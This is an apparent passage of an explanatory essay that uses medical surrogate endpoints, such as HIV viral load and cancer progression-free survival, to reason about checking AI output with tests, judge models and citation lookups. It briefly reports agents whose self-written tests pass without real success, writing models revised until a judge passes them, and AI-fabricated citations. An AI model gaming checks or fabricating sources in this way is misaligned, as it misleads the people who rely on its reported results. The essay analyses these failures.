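The amount of HIV in a patient's blood, or *viral load*, is one of the better surrogates. In 1997 an FDA advisory committee considered whether drug companies could use it instead of waiting to see who became ill or died. Researchers from companies, universities and government had analyzed multiple trials with more than 5,000 patients and found that those whose viral load fell soon after they started treatment were less likely to get sicker or die (FDA, *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements*, 2002). This was true for different drug combinations, for patients with stronger and weaker immune systems, and for those with and without earlier treatment. The committee agreed to accept viral load, and recommended that the FDA also look for consistent changes in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

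Viral load and CD4 count might not have predicted illness and death as well for new HIV drugs, since nobody had tested the drugs' effect on either directly. A study reported by aidsmap checked this, using data on 779 new AIDS-related illnesses and 125 deaths. At any given viral load and CD4 count, patients had similar rates of illness and death whichever drugs they took, including newer ones. This is close to Prentice's main criterion, although doctors may have chosen drugs partly according to how ill each patient was.

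Viral load doesn't measure a drug's side effects, so the FDA evaluates safety separately. Most of the HIV drugs that had received accelerated approval by 2002 had safety data from at least 400 to 500 patients treated for about six months.

### How often surrogates predict survival

Cancer researchers have tested many surrogates, with very mixed results. *Progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, *disease-free survival* is the time until it returns or the patient dies, and *response rate* is the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) covers 39 evaluations of surrogates in colorectal cancer. *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials* (Conforti and Loibl, 2025) covers 11 trials in early breast cancer, and *Surrogate endpoints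 for overall survival in randomized clinical trials testing antibody-drug conjugates* (2025) covers 25 trials of drugs that use an antibody to carry a toxin to the tumor. The table shows how well each surrogate predicted a treatment's effect on overall survival.

| Setting | Surrogate | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II or III colon cancer | Disease-free survival | 0.92 |
| Antibody-drug conjugates, advanced tumors | Progression-free survival | 0.79 |
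| Metastatic colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | 0.55 |
| Antibody-drug conjugates, advanced tumors | Response rate | 0.47 |
| Early breast cancer | Invasive disease-free survival | 0.46 |
| Metastatic colorectal cancer | Response rate | 0.33 |
| Early breast cancer | No invasive cancer left at surgery | 0.07 |

The colorectal figures are medians across several evaluations, and some of the others are quite uncertain. The last row's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.48. Still, the same surrogate clearly does better in some settings than in others. In early breast cancer, invasive disease-free survival also became much more informative with longer follow-up, up to about three years.

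An older review suggests that good surrogates are a minority. In *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (2015), Prasad, Kim and colleagues found 65 published correlations between effects on a surrogate and effects on survival. They classed 52% as low, 25% as medium and 23% as high.

Even when a drug improves both the surrogate and survival, the surrogate may exaggerate the benefit. Rahimzadeh, Li and colleagues, in *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)*, pooled 194 trials that reported both. The drugs cut the risk of progression or recurrence by 45% but the risk of death by only 24%. In advanced ovarian cancer, the reductions were 45% and 13%. The reductions were almost identical, at 28% and 29%, for immune checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumors.

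These trials all supported approved drugs, so they can't show how often a promising surrogate result isn't followed by longer survival. When patients switch to the new drug after their cancer progresses, the switch can also obscure some of the drug's effect on survival. Similar averages don't prove that progression predicts survival from one trial to the next.

For many surrogates outside cancer, nobody has published this kind of comparison. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports that a team led by Joshua Wallach studied 37 surrogates on the FDA's list for chronic diseases and found no meta-analysis of the link to any clinical outcome for 22 of them. Surrogates also seem to be chosen more for convenience than for predictive power. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (RAPS)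 reports that response rate has become the most common surrogate behind US cancer approvals in the last decade, even though it predicts survival less well than progression-free survival does.

### Conditions for trusting a pass

The difference between viral load and extra heartbeats suggests that the most important question about a link test, a test suite or a judge model is whether anyone has compared it with the claim itself. Researchers compared viral load with illness and death before the FDA relied on it for full approval. For extra heartbeats, doctors had only a plausible mechanism and a correlation. Many software checks also rest only on a plausible story, such as the idea that an agent whose own tests pass has probably understood the task. When Wang and colleagues compared such passes with hidden tests, the passes turned out to be almost worthless as evidence.

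The comparison must also cover the population to which people now want to apply the check. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* advises researchers to specify the clinical endpoint, class of treatment and patients for which a surrogate is reasonable. People can overextend bad results as well as good ones. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly applied the arrhythmia trial's findings to patients with other heart conditions, such as stable coronary artery disease, without direct evidence. For AI output, the population depends on the system that wrote it, the subject and the kind of claim, so a judge model that works well on news summaries may fail on legal briefs.

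Finally, a measured link between the check and the claim may not hold if people start selecting outputs to pass the check. Suppose experts read 500 citations that a judge model has passed and find that 95% are good. If a company then has its writing model revise each citation until the judge passes it, the 95% no longer applies, because it was measured on citations that nobody had adjusted to suit the judge.

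Even without cheating, a drug company that screens compounds for their ability to suppress extra heartbeats will pick powerful suppressors, whatever else they do to the heart. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, the philosopher Holman goes further and blames the antiarrhythmic disaster on massive sponsorship bias. Two safeguards are to hide some checks from whoever produces the work and to remeasure the link between the proxy and the claim from time to time. The FDA warns in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* that it may stop accepting a surrogate it accepted in the past.

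Checking a proxy is enough when the proxy is all that someone needs to know. For example, a librarian who wants to order copies of 1,000 cited papers needs to know only that the papers exist, which a lookup tests directly.

### Cheap checks as filters

If a claim can be true only when the proxy holds, a failed check can show that the claim is false, even if a pass means very little. Relying on a failure in this way doesn't require studying how well a pass predicts the claim. For example, it would be a waste to have an expert examine a program that won't start.

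Drug developers use surrogates in a similar way. Molenberghs and colleagues note that researchers accept them more readily in early trials, which help decide what to study further, than in the final trials before approval. But this kind of filter makes mistakes that a reference lookup doesn't. A drug could prolong life without shrinking tumors, so a company that drops every drug with a poor response rate will lose some good ones. Because a claim can be true even when the proxy check fails, software tests that require an unstated function name also reject working patches.

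A filter saves money if it costs less than the expensive checks it makes unnecessary. Suppose looking up a reference costs $0.01 and having somebody read the source costs $5. Lookups then save money if they catch more than one fabrication per 500 citations. In Jeong's study of biomedical agents, 0.7% of identifiers were fabricated. At that rate, 1,000 lookups would cost $10 and save $35 of reading. The *Lancet* study found about one fabrication per 31,000 references in published biomedical papers. At that rate, the same $10 of lookups would save about 16 cents of reading.

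### The cost of checking 1,000 citations

Suppose an AI system has written a report with 1,000 citations, of which 100 are fabricated, 150 are unsupported and 750 are good. Lookups catch all the fabrications, and careful reading catches all errors of both kinds. The publisher removes whatever it catches.

| Procedure | Cost | Bad citations left |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | 250 of 1,000 |
| Look up all 1,000 | $10 | 150 of 900 |
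| Look up all 1,000, then read a random 60 of the 900 that remain | $310 | About 140 of 890 |
| Look up all 1,000, then read all 900 that remain | $4,510 | 0 of 750 |
| Read all 1,000 | $5,000 | 0 of 750 |

Looking up the references first gives the same result as the last option for $490 less, so there is no reason to choose the last option. The lookups alone are also cheap, at 10 cents per error removed. But one in six of the remaining citations is still bad, and a publisher who stops there has no way of knowing that.

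The $300 sample removes only about 10 errors, and its main benefit is an estimate of the overall error rate. If the reader finds 10 unsupported citations among the 60, the estimated rate is 17%, and the true rate is probably between 8% and 26%. That range is imprecise but narrow enough to rule out calling the citations reliable. The sample has to be random, because results from the 60 sources that are easiest to obtain may not apply to the others.

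Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked a sample of the data in their study. Independent reviewers went through all the entries for randomly selected drug applications, in several rounds, and resolved any disagreements. They stopped when the discrepancies were close to zero, after covering 20% of the applications for new drugs and 30% of those for new uses of existing drugs.

### How much the stakes matter

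Reading all 900 remaining citations costs $4,500 and removes 150 errors, or $30 per error. This is worth doing if an unsupported citation would cause more than $30 of harm on average. The harm would certainly exceed that in a guideline on drug doses, but it might not in a hobby group's reading list. If only 2% of the 900 were unsupported, reading them all would cost $250 per error, and the publisher of an ordinary report might reasonably decide against it.

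In general, reading is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *r*, where *p* is the share of remaining citations that are bad, *L* is the average harm from leaving one in, and *r* is the cost of reading one source. With *r* at $5 and *L* at $100, the break-even error rate is 5%. If 10 citations in a sample of 60 are bad, the publisher should clearly read the rest. If none are bad, the true rate is probably below 5%, and the publisher can stop. If 3 are bad, the rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%, so the publisher should read more before deciding.

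Some errors also do more harm than others. If 50 of the citations support the report's main recommendation, reading those 50 costs $250 and may prevent most of the harm. A publisher who can afford it should still check the random sample too, because the writer may have taken more care over the important citations than over the rest.

A faster check is sometimes the better choice even when the stakes are high, because waiting can also do harm. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts a weaker surrogate, one "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, if the disease is serious and the drug offers something that existing treatments don't. The company must agree to do further studies to establish the benefit. This approach can be worthwhile for patients who would otherwise die before the final trial ends.

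Approving drugs early on the basis of surrogates makes sense only if later studies follow. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drugs approved this way went on to show better survival. Some of the others may work, but nobody has shown it. The same paper cites an analysis that found surrogates save relatively little time. A publisher in a hurry could likewise release a report after looking up its citations, label them as unread, and have somebody read them the following week. This makes sense only if readers can wait to act on the report and the publisher does have the citations read.

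### Saying what somebody checked

Readers can't make any of these judgements if a report describes its citations only as "verified". Medical papers often leave out the equivalent information. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* reports an analysis of 626 trials in which 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined 18 appraisals of cancer drugs for Britain's health service. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates but gave a measure of the link to the final outcome for only 6.

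The FDA's vocabulary is helpful because it distinguishes surrogates by the strength of their evidence. As *A Perspective on Biomarkers, Candidates for Surrogate End Points* (2026) explains, a surrogate is a "candidate" while researchers are still assessing it, "reasonably likely" if there are strong reasons to expect it to work but too little clinical evidence, and "validated" if strong clinical evidence shows that it predicts a specific benefit. Readers who see "reasonably likely" therefore know that the link between the surrogate and the benefit is still an assumption.

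A report on the 1,000 citations could say:

> On December 3 a program looked up all 1,000 references. It found no record of 100, which we removed. An editor then read 60 of the remaining 900 sources, chosen at random, and found that 10 did not support the sentences citing them. We removed those 10 as well. Nobody has read the other 840 sources, and we estimate that between 8% and 26% of them do not support their sentences.

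This is longer than "citations verified", but a reader can tell what the program established, what the editor established and how much work remains. The date matters because pages change. If the writing system had been allowed to revise its citations after seeing the results, the statement should also include that fact and the number of attempts.

For software, "passes 40 tests written by the agent that wrote the program" is much more informative than "tested". For a proof, the statement should include the theorem that Lean accepted and the names of the people who compared it with the original conjecture, or the fact that nobody has.
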